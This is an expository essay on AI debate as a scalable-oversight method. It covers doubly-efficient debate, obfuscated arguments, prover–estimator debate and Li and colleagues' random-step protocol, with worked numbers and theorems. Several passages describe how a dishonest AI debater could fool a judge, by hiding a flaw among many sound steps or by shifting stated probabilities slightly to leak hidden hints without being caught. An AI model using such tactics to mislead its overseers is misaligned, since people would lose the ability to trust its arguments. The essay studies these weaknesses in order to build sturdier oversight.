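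When every step must hold, it is enough to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones hold, because multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the conclusion. A rule such as "most must hold" also requires estimates for cases where some steps fail. Describing the probabilities of every combination of ten yes-or-no steps can take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers. In prover–estimator debate, a later protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater gives probabilities for all the combinations at once, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of steps under each claim.

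### The share of judges and the chance of a fact

"This step is 75% likely" can mean that 75% of judges would say yes to it, which is a natural reading for a vague step such as A1 (whether the trials have clear flaws). It can also express a credence, someone's confidence that a particular fact holds. B2 has to be read this way because, if the university subsidises coffee, the extra coffee will either replace energy drinks or not, whatever share of judges expects it to.

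Asking more judges gives a more precise estimate of the share who say yes. If 75 out of 100 say yes, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, and with the same share of 10,000 judges it is 0.85 points. However many judges answer, the share doesn't measure their credence. If every judge thinks B2 is 60% likely and has to answer yes or no, they all say yes, so the share is 100% while the credence is 60%. The judges could report their credences instead, but the average would still be an opinion about something nobody has observed.

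The two also need different tests. Anyone can check a stated share by asking enough judges that one question. No one can check a 90% credence in a single claim on its own, because the claim is either true or false. Testing such credences requires many claims held at 90%, about nine in ten of which should turn out to be true.

Multiplying a share of judges by a debater's credence gives a number that is easy to misread. If 75% of judges accept A1 and a debater has 60% credence in B2, the product is 45%. If whether a judge accepts A1 is unrelated to whether B2 is true, that 45% is the debater's credence that a randomly chosen judge accepts A1 and that B2 is true, not the chance that both steps are true.

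The methods for judging long arguments differ in which of these they need:

| Method | What a step's probability means | What asking more judges does |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules and conditional estimates | Credence that the step is true | Does not measure it |
| Doubly-efficient debate with random answers | Share of judges who would say yes | Measures it |
| Prover–estimator debate | Credence in a step that has a fixed right answer | Does not measure it |
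| The protocol of Li and colleagues | None, since the judge's answer to each question is fixed | Nothing, since the answer never changes |
| Majority vote by a panel | Share of judges who get a fixed answer right | Reduces error if most judges are right and their mistakes are independent |

### Doubly-efficient debate with random answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. It is called doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only a little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge looks at only one step. In the simplest version, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. One debater writes out every step, the opponent names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step.

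To model the fuzziness of human judgement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues then let the judge's answers vary at random, so there is no longer a single correct way to write out the steps. In the caffeine meta-analysis, two people who follow the same instructions may ask different judges whether a study has a clear flaw and get different answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define the correct conclusion as yes if the instructions lead to yes in more than two thirds of runs, and no if they lead to yes in fewer than one third. The theorem does not cover questions in between.

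The debate then goes as follows:

1. At each step, the first debater states the probability that the answer is yes, given the earlier answers that the step depends on.
2. The debaters generate a random number together. Each asks a separate copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, they record a yes, and otherwise a no.
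3. The opponent may stop the debate if it thinks that the stated probability is wrong.
4. If the opponent stops the debate, the judge answers the disputed question many times. The opponent wins if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability. Otherwise the first debater wins.
5. If the opponent never stops the debate, the last recorded answer is the result.

The shared number prevents either debater from choosing a convenient outcome. As long as one of them picks its number at random and neither knows the other's, every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

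In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the first debater leaves a caffeine study out of the analysis and gives a 0.75 probability that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. Suppose the debaters' copies supply 0.62 and 0.71. These add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number gives a shared number of 0.33. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, the study stays out. If the shared number had been 0.80, the study would have gone in.

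If the opponent stops the debate at this point, the question goes to human raters. The first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The opponent can't win by proving that the study is sound, because the dispute is only about how people would answer. For the same reason, a debater who is rightly certain that the study is flawed still loses if it says 100% when only 75% of raters agree.

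Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater arguing for yes wins at least 60% of the time when yes is correct, and that a dishonest debater arguing for yes wins at most 40% of the time against an honest opponent when yes is incorrect. Taking the majority result of about 65 debates on the same question raises the chance of a correct outcome to about 95%.

### How far small shifts move the conclusion

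No debater can predict the share of yes answers exactly, and no finite number of raters can measure it exactly. The protocol therefore has to tolerate small differences, and these might add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the damage with a constant K, which depends on the instructions and on how the judge answers. Replace the judge with any other judge, and let δ be the largest resulting change in the probability of yes on any question. The probability that the instructions lead to yes must then change by less than

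K × δ.

With K = 2, if no question's share of yes answers changes by more than one percentage point, the conclusion changes by less than two percentage points.

K might be large because small changes in the judges' answers can compound over many questions. For example, an argument might have T = 1,000 questions that must all get a yes, and judges who always say yes. If the chance of yes on each question drops from 100% to 99.9%, a shift of 1/T, the conclusion's probability drops from 100% to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone comparing the old and new judges on a single question would hardly notice a difference.

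For still smaller shifts in this example, the conclusion moves by almost T times the shift, so K is about T. K can't be much larger than that for any argument of T steps. Suppose we run the instructions with both judges, using the same random numbers. The chance that their answers differ is at most δ at each step, so the chance that they differ anywhere is at most Tδ, as with judging errors in a full check.

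K can also be small. If 90% of judges would say yes to each question and the majority of answers decides the conclusion, K stays below 2.5 however many questions there are. The shares of judges saying yes would have to fall by about 40 points before the conclusion was likely to change.

### Twenty million answers

When the opponent stops the debate, the number of answers the judge must give grows with K². If K doubles, the stated probability has to be twice as accurate, and measuring a share twice as accurately takes four times as many answers.

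The alternative is to carry out the instructions once with real judges, which takes at most T answers. The debate therefore saves judging effort on long arguments only if K² grows more slowly than T. When 1,000 questions must all get a yes, K² is about a million, so the debate would take far more effort than asking all 1,000 questions. A majority rule also saves nothing in the long run if judges are split almost evenly on each of N questions, because K is then about 0.8√N and K² grows in proportion to N.

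The most favourable case is a K that stays the same as arguments get longer. Even then, the published numbers are enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up. The opponent wins if the measured share differs from the stated probability by 1/(4d) or more, and the judge answers the question

192 × d² × ln 100

times. With K = 1, d is 150, so the two numbers must agree to within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The judge has to give about 19.9 million answers. At one minute each, that would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 166 years. An argument would need more than 20 million questions before one stopped debate took less judging than asking every question.

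These constants were not optimised, so they are a poor guide to the smallest number of answers that would work. The proof requires the measured share to be within 1/1,200 of the true share 98% of the time, which takes about two million answers by a standard normal approximation. It also requires that small shifts move the conclusion by no more than 1/150. Raising that limit to 1/10 would reduce the number of answers to about 9,000, but the debate would then separate correct from incorrect claims only narrowly, so a reliable result would take many more repetitions.

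Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in Lean. That version takes its random numbers from an outside source and uses different constants. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants.

Even 9,000 people is a lot to poll on one disputed question about a caffeine study. A trusted AI model could give that many answers quickly, but its answers may not split the way people's would. The honest debater also has to predict the share within the tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether approximately correct predictions of human judgement would be enough.

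Another of their open questions is what happens when the judge answers some questions incorrectly. If three quarters of raters call a sound study flawed because they all misunderstand the same statistic, the honest debater has to report 75%, and asking more raters only confirms that figure.

### Biases too small to change the winner

K limits how far small inaccuracies can move the conclusion, but a debater can also use them to hint at something outside the question. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debater who does this by shifting every stated probability slightly in one direction. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

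They show that if the shift is less than 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the instructions lead to yes. With K = 1, this covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

But these hints accumulate over many steps. If a debater shifts the probability by Δ at each of T steps, the information that the record reveals about the hidden claim grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until little is left to reveal. With a shift of 1/2,400 per step, the hints would become substantial after about six million steps. This assumes that no step's probability is close to 0 or 1, where a debater has little room to shift it.

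Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent should also be able to challenge the average error over the last W steps. Random errors in both directions tend to cancel in an average, but a constant shift remains. The test can detect shifts of about 1/(d√W), so it needs a window of more than 256 steps to catch the shifts that the original protocol lets through. In their analysis, an honest debater arguing for a correct yes still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater that keeps up a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work because it checks a whole window of steps instead of one.

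All of this requires the first debater to write out the argument in steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it reach an answer quickly, but an argument for that answer that people could check might be as long as all the text the system learned from. To avoid writing it all out, debaters have to go back to expanding only the disputed parts, which works only if the opponent can tell which part is wrong.

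## Handling an argument whose wrong step nobody can find

Suppose someone defends the coffee subsidy with a 200-page statistical analysis whose result contradicts several large, careful trials. Everyone, including the person who wrote it, is sure the analysis contains a mistake, but nobody can find it. This is an obfuscated argument. In a recursive debate, the opponent has to name a wrong step, so here it can only guess.

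Barnes and Christiano credit Geoffrey Irving and others with raising the general problem years before their 2020 post. They added, from watching people debate, that a dishonest debater can often make an argument in ordinary language whose wrong step nobody can find, and that this is hard to tell apart from honest play.

### A composite number nobody can factor

A computer can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Those are easy to find by hand, but factoring is much harder for RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes published as a challenge. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is composite, but nobody knows a practical way to find the two primes.

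Suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, because the number's smaller prime factor lies in one of the intervals. Both debaters know this, but neither can tell which claim is false. An opponent who could reliably pick the right interval in every round could factor the number. An opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking correctly in each round, and a one in 1,000 chance of doing so three rounds in a row. If it guesses wrong, the debate ends at a true step and the dishonest debater wins.

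The opponent, who can't say which of the ten claims is false, can still protest that one must be, but a dishonest debater can make the same protest against a sound argument. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest debater runs a test to show that RSA-2048 is composite, and supports the test with two steps, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test is reliable. The dishonest debater replies that one of these steps is wrong, but can't say which.

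Spot checks do little to distinguish a sound argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right. If one leaf in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 100 at random finds it 10% of the time. A judge who read all 1,000 and wrongly rejected good leaves at the lawyers' rate of 4% would reject about 40 of them along with the false one.

Barnes and Christiano think a real debate could handle factoring itself, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Failing to find a mistake is therefore stronger evidence that none exists than failing to find a factor would be. They worry about arguments where the honest debater has no such explanation, or has one based on long experience that they can't convey to the judge.

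The same problem removes the advantage of expanding only the disputed parts of an argument. If an AI system takes 1,000 shortcuts and each needs another 1,000 steps to spell out, a debate over one shortcut takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if the opponent doesn't know which shortcut to dispute, the system has to spell out all of them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discusses a possible defence, in which the opponent gives the debater a related problem built around an answer the opponent already knows. For example, the opponent can multiply two large primes it has chosen and ask which interval contains a factor of the product. If the debater can't answer, the judge has little reason to believe its claims about the intervals of RSA-2048. The defence works in some cases and fails in others. Against the 200-page analysis, the opponent would need a similar analysis containing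 a mistake it had planted, and the judge would have to agree that the two were equally hard to check.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano ran their debates between people, on physics problems that the judges could not solve alone. They first recruited judges from Positly, an online platform for finding research participants, but many of these judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one question wrong on an easy physics quiz.

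In each round, the debaters answered the question, supported their answers with further questions and answers, and objected to each other's answers. To choose where the debate went next, a debater had to give up a little of its score, which stopped dishonest debaters from returning to the same question forever. If neither debater would give up any score, the debate ended.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in these examples without reading every step, and at the early splits it was unclear which half of the argument contained it.

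They also looked for features that distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how its author came to believe the conclusion, but an honest expert who relied on intuition also has to give the judge an argument different from their original reasoning. Like obfuscated arguments, the honest ones were long and depended on nearly every step. One set of honest arguments had about 30 nodes (claims and steps) in each tree, with less than half of the tree written out. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its author expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, and thought this part needed rebuilding around all the forces on the iceberg.

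This evidence comes from a few people working on a few problems. A commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The flaws may therefore be easier to find than they seemed, but an AI system might be better than people at hiding them.

### A difference of four percentage points

The disagreements about leaves in the partial honest arguments were small, at most a probability of about 100% against 96%, and they often required the judge to be at least 99% confident. They can still decide a debate, because a conclusion that needs 30 independent steps, each 96% likely, has only a 29% chance of being true.

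A judge with an ordinary error rate can't detect a difference this small. Lawyers who read a flawless argument would reject 4% of its steps, the same share that the dishonest debater says are flawed. If 4% of the steps were flawed, lawyers with the same error rates would accept about 93% of all steps instead of 96%. Telling these two rates apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 570 independent verdicts, compared with 74 from a judge who never made mistakes.

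Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only conclusions whose arguments would survive a random search for flaws. Such an argument is either small enough for the search to find a single flaw or robust enough that a single flaw doesn't matter. They had hoped that debaters with limited computing power could settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE. They now expected to reach only MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an efficient checker, which may use random numbers, can read in full. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of that kind.

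### Stating a doubt instead of finding the flaw

In 2025, researchers proposed a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it in plain language. One debater, the prover, answers the question and splits the argument into steps. The other, the estimator, says how likely each step is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

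1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into steps.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the steps, including how they depend on each other.
4. The aggregation rule turns these into a new probability for the claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference. If the prover said "about right", nothing changes.
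5. The prover picks a step whose probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues with that step.
6. At a leaf, the judge rules on the step, and the ruling takes the place of the new probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and each round counts F times as much as the one before. F measures how easily small errors in the steps can overturn the conclusion, and it is 3 when three steps must all hold.

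In the coffee argument, suppose the prover is in favour of the subsidy and says "too low" every time. With invented probabilities, the debate might go like this:

| Stage | Estimator's earlier figure | What it is compared with | Weight | Prover's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | 40% for the subsidy | the prover's yes | 1/27 | 0.015 |
| Split into A, B and C | 40% for the subsidy | 55% that all three hold | 1/9 | 0.017 |
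| B split into B1, B2 and B3 | 80% for B | 80% that all three hold | 1/3 | 0 |
| Judge rules on B1 | 90% for B1 | yes | 1 | 0.10 |

The prover gains at the first split because the estimator contradicted itself. The opening answer is scored differently from the other stages. A random draw comes out as yes with the estimator's probability, here 40%, and the prover earns 1/27 if its answer matches the draw.

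The weights protect an honest prover from an estimator that keeps giving false probabilities. Such an estimator must either switch to accurate figures, which contradicts what it said before, or keep giving false ones until the judge rules against it. An honest prover may have lost points by then, but the later round carries enough weight to make up for them.

### One hidden flaw among ten steps

The debater from the earlier example, who claims that RSA-2048 is prime, is now the prover. To keep the numbers small, we assume that the judge can check the parts once the argument has been split into ten and each part has been split into ten again. This gives 100 leaves, one of which is false.

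The estimator can determine that the number is composite, so it gives "RSA-2048 is prime" a probability of 0%. It can't determine which interval contains the factor, so it gives each of the ten steps a 1/q = 1/10 chance of being the only false one. Each step is then 90% likely to be true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. This matches the 0% for the original claim, so the split doesn't help the prover. When the prover picks an interval and splits it again, the estimator gives each new step a 1/q² = 1/100 chance of being false.

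At the leaf, the prover can say that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the leaf is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. If it can't locate the factor any better than the estimator can, its average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. In the older kind of debate, the dishonest debater would have won 99 times out of 100 against an opponent who guessed. Here it gains nothing on average, and the estimator doesn't need to find the factor.

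Suppose instead that the number is prime, and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities. The prover says that 99% is too low, and because the leaf is true, the prover gains 0.01 every time. An honest prover therefore does better than a dishonest one, as the protocol is designed to ensure.

The difference is tiny, though, and the judge sees the same estimates in both cases. To tell the two provers apart by their scores, someone has to see the dishonest one lose, and it takes about 300 debates to have a 95% chance of that. It would be less work for a judge to read all 100 leaves.

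The protocol deals with debaters who can't find a flaw, but it still depends on the judge ruling correctly. If the judge rejects 4% of true leaves, as the lawyers did, the honest prover who says that 99% is too low loses 0.03 on average instead of gaining 0.01, because the judge accepts the true leaf only 96% of the time.

### What the protocol guarantees

The first guarantee, completeness, protects honest provers. Against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power, an honest prover can earn an average of at least

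1/Fᵈ⁺¹,

where d is the depth of the tree. In the coffee tree, this is 1/27. The prover must be able to answer every step correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that the conclusion can't hinge on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps.

The second guarantee, soundness, limits what dishonest provers can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward over many questions to at most

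(share of questions answered correctly) × 1/Fᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin. In debates shaped like the coffee tree, a prover that is right 90% of the time can average no more than 0.9/27 + η, so it would earn more by being right every time. Soundness holds only on average, and the scores in a single debate may still favour the wrong side.

Soundness doesn't require stable arguments, so Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for the protocol's usefulness but not its safety. If the prover has only fragile arguments, training still gives it no reason to lie, but it may not learn to give correct answers. Developers could notice this because the prover's average reward would stay below 1/Fᵈ⁺¹.

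Together, the guarantees imply that a prover in equilibrium answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. For 99% accuracy, ε has to be 0.002. (An earlier version of the proof gave 1 − 4ε, so 0.0025 would be enough.) This ε also limits how often the assumptions may fail. The prover may lack a stable argument on at most ε/Fᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and may be unable to answer some step on at most the same fraction. With the coffee tree's F = 3 and d = 2, each limit is about seven questions in 100,000. With three levels of ten steps that must all hold, each limit is two in ten million.

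The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. The proof allows it a number of operations that grows in proportion to

q × 2³ᵠ × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question, and each operation may consult the prover's own model. The factor 2³ᵠ is 512 for three steps under each claim and about a billion for ten. This is an upper limit, and a cheaper estimator may exist. A designer can lower the cost by using fewer steps in each split, but that leaves less room for steps that back each other up.

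Finally, the estimator has to know what the prover knows. A commenter asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. In the factoring example, such a prover could steer towards true leaves and collect 0.01 every time. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is stronger or very different.

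Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as one against claims that sound negative. If the estimator ignores the bias, it loses when the judge rules. If it predicts the biased rulings, its probabilities may contradict each other, and the prover can exploit that. Irving called this kind of bias a big issue. It can spoil the answer even if the judge reads the whole argument.

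### Training models to play

The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If the prover has any test that distinguishes these estimates from the truth by more than δ on average, the proof adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. This repeats until no test works, which takes at most 9 × 2ᵠ/δ² corrections, or 7,200 for three steps and a δ of 0.1. But making the corrections requires already knowing the right answers, so in practice training has to find the estimator some other way.

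Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) reports what they describe as the first complete experiment to train language models on the protocol. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with passages of several thousand words. Both debaters began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and larger commercial models stood in for the judge. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's rulings. They trained the prover after every fifth batch, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for splits that led to correct answers.

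Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it remained almost identical to the model it started from. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's steps had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

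Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They argue that the failure is structural and that the theory's incentives don't turn into something models can learn by ordinary training. Their experiment can't show this, because its models could barely split a claim into sensible steps, and models of that size are far weaker than the best ones of 2026. Their training also differed from the protocol by rewarding the estimator directly for accuracy. They didn't test obfuscated arguments either, since their debates were short and they had no set of arguments with hidden flaws. A better test would start with models that can already split claims well, then give them arguments in which the researchers had hidden flaws.

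### Whether the problem is solved

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes wrote that the mathematics impressed her but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, with its claim to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why the result wasn't a larger advance, given that it stops obfuscated arguments from earning rewards. Barnes answered that a judge could always have done this by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her original problem was how to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

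Irving agreed with her assessment. The post itself leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Irving wanted more experiments with people and more datasets designed to expose obfuscation, because he thought later studies had been too small to detect it.

Barnes saw two ways debate might still succeed. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument. She thought it possible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Or someone might design a protocol that identifies when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. A judge could then trust a long argument if a capable opponent had looked for a flaw and found none.

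A later result by Li and colleagues supports her caution. Their protocol handles the same stable arguments, but it is guaranteed to work on every individual question instead of on average. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the other side does, whereas in prover–estimator debate the estimator's best reply may depend on the prover's strategy in complicated ways. In the new protocol, the second debater doesn't need to know which step is wrong. It picks a step at random by a fixed rule and exposes a wrong answer with probability at least 1/Fᵈ.

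But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats the judge as a black box. If every leaf is a different question, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time must look up the judge's answers to at least 0.8 × Fᵈ leaves. With three levels of ten steps, all of which must hold, that is 800 of the 1,000 leaves, even if an honest opponent helps. Better rules therefore can't spare the judge from reading most of a true but fragile argument of this kind.

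## Choosing arguments that survive small errors in their steps

When nobody can find the wrong step in an argument, it helps if a single wrong step can't change the conclusion. Whether a wrong step changes the conclusion depends on the aggregation rule and on the answers to the steps. A designer can often choose a form of argument that tolerates a few mistakes.

### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined one kind of tolerance for prover–estimator debate. Take the right probabilities for the steps under a claim and change each of them by less than ε. The split is (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability of the claim always changes by less than

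ρ × ε,

where ρ is below 1. If ε is 10 percentage points and ρ is ½, for example, errors of up to 10 points on every step move the claim by less than 5 points.

"All must hold" fails this test for any number of steps. Suppose all q steps are true, so each has a probability of 100%, and someone lowers each to just above 1 − ε. The probability of the claim then falls by almost

1 − (1 − ε)^q.

With one step, the claim falls by ε, which is already too much, and every further step makes the fall larger. With three steps and an ε of 10%, the claim falls by 27 points.

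The rule "most must hold" passes the stability test when all three steps are true. The conclusion then fails only if at least two steps fail, which has a probability of 3ε² − 2ε³. This is less than ε/2 when ε is below about 0.19, so the split is stable with ρ = ½. When ε is 10%, the probability of the conclusion falls by 2.8 percentage points.

Even a claim that rests on just one other claim is unstable, because any error in that other claim carries over in full. Many arguments have this weakness because they begin by spelling out what a vague question means. If the debater gets that wrong, later evidence won't help. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that in practice most computations will have at least one such unstable point. The theorems on prover–estimator debate assume that everyone knows the answer at those points,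 which AISI calls unrealistic for natural-language debates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite meta-analysis as a precedent for stability, since scientists often drop each study in turn to see whether the overall result changes. If a meta-analysis of twelve trials finds a benefit from caffeine, but the benefit disappears when one trial is left out, readers have reason to doubt it.

Enough evidence can make an unstable split stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt von Neumann's method by replacing each step with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence for it. If three steps must all hold and each rests on a vote of three pieces, the split is stable with ρ = ½ for any ε below about 5.8%. With five pieces per step, that limit rises to about 14.7%. But the evidence needed multiplies at every level of the tree. With three pieces at each level, a leaf needs nine pieces at depth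 2 and 243 at depth 5. The protocol can't check that the pieces are independent, so someone has to establish that separately.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Stability covers only errors that stay small regardless of how the earlier steps were answered, so it doesn't cover errors that occur together. If the same misunderstanding makes all three steps wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is also wrong 10% of the time, rather than the 2.8% expected if the errors were independent.

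Fractional block sensitivity, F, allows for such errors. Li and colleagues took it from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. Start with the debater's yes-or-no answers to the steps. A sensitive block is any set of steps where reversing all the answers in the set reverses the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. Then F is the solution of a linear program:

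F is the largest possible sum of all the weights w_B if, for each step, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

F measures how much an argument can magnify errors in the worst case. If each step is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most F × ε, however the errors are related. Some pattern of errors reaches this limit if F × ε is at most 1. For three true steps under "most must hold", F is 1.5, so the limit is 1.5ε, the same as Adams and Levine found for redundant premises.

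Li and colleagues put a modelling assumption to a majority vote of published papers. If the debater says that 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false for the conclusion that most papers support it to be false. If the debater says that only 50 do, one false answer is enough.

| Rule | Steps the debater says are true | False answers needed to overturn the conclusion | F |
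|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Most of 99 | 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All of 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |

In each row, F is the second column divided by the third. Li and colleagues give F = 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is the value when the number of papers is very large. For "all must hold" with q true steps, F = q.

F also depends on which side the debater takes. A debater only has to name one false step to show that a claim fails under "all must hold". F is then 1, its lowest possible value, since nobody needs to look at anything else.

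F tracks stability only loosely, though Li and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. That one-step refutation has an F of 1 and is unstable, because an error in its only step carries over in full to the conclusion. An argument with two true steps that must both hold has an F of 2 and is also unstable, but a unanimous vote of 99 papers has almost the same F and is very stable.

### Drawing a step at random

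The debate protocol that Li and colleagues built on F needs a second set of weights, on the steps. The opponent gives each step i a weight tᵢ so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible. By a standard theorem on linear programs, this smallest sum is F. In the example with 66 papers, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero.

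The debate then goes as follows:

1. The debater answers the main question.
2. It splits the claim into steps and answers yes or no to each. It loses at once if the aggregation rule, applied to these answers, contradicts its answer to the claim.
3. The opponent works out F. If F is above a limit that both sides accepted beforehand, the argument is too sensitive and the debater loses at once.
4. Otherwise the opponent draws a step at random, with chances in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues with that step.
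5. At a leaf, the judge answers the question, and the debater wins if its own answer was the same.

Solving the linear program and drawing a step are mechanical, so an ordinary computer program could play the opponent. That would also prevent a dishonest opponent from steering towards leaves that the judge tends to get wrong.

To see why the draw works, suppose the debater's answer to a claim is false. Then at least one of its answers to the steps is false as well, because the rule would have given the right answer to the claim if all of them were true. Correcting the false answers would reverse the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and their total weight is at least 1. The total weight of all the steps is at most F. The opponent therefore draws a false answer with probability at least 1/F, and the debater has to defend it one level down. After d levels, the debater is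 defending a false answer at a leaf with probability at least

1/Fᵈ.

If F is 4 and the tree has five levels, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. At that minimum rate, it takes about 3,070 runs to catch one 95% of the time. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion leaves in the full tree if each claim rests on 99 steps. A debater that gives more false answers than it needs to is easier to catch. An honest debater whose splits all stay within the limit wins every run.

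### Why about Fᵈ questions are necessary

The block weights show why, as Li and colleagues proved, no protocol can do much better when the judge is a black box.

Suppose the main claim is true, and we draw a sensitive block at random in proportion to the weights w_B. Any given step is in that block with probability at most 1/F. We then draw a block in the same way for each step in the first block, and continue down to the leaves. Reversing the judge's answers on all the leaves this selects would make the main claim false, but any given leaf is selected with probability at most 1/Fᵈ. Someone who reads m leaves therefore has at most an m/Fᵈ chance of seeing an answer that differs between the two cases.

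With F = 4 and d = 5, a checker that is right 90% of the time in both cases has to read at least 820 leaves, even if it can see the whole tree. The proof assumes that the answer to one leaf gives no information about the others.

### Why the PCP theorem doesn't help

A checker can do much better with ordinary mathematical proofs. According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem means that any proof a computer could efficiently check in full can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of places, however long the proof is. A false claim passes one such check at most half the time, so it passes 20 checks less than once in a million times.

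This is possible because the rewriting, which usually uses polynomials, spreads every error over most of the proof. For example, a list of 11 numbers can be rewritten by finding the polynomial of degree at most 10 that has these values at the points 1 to 11, then calculating its value at 1,009 points, using arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009. Changing one number in the list changes the polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points, so comparing the old and new ones at one random point exposes the change about 99% of the time, compared with 9% for checking one random number in the original list.

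Now suppose the 11 numbers are a judge's verdicts on 11 leaves. The value at point 500 is a weighted sum of all 11, which might include terms such as three times the verdict on fairness and minus seven times the verdict on the cafés. A judge can't be asked for that sum directly, and calculating it requires all 11 verdicts, which the checker wanted to avoid collecting. With a mathematical proof, the rules for checking each step are themselves formulas that polynomials can represent. Li and colleagues write that doing the same for human judgement would essentially require reading the code that implements it.

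Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that this obstacle is real for computations that consult a random oracle, a black box whose answers are random and unrelated to each other. They show that no short proof can establish that such a computation was carried out correctly in every case, even if the checker can question the prover.

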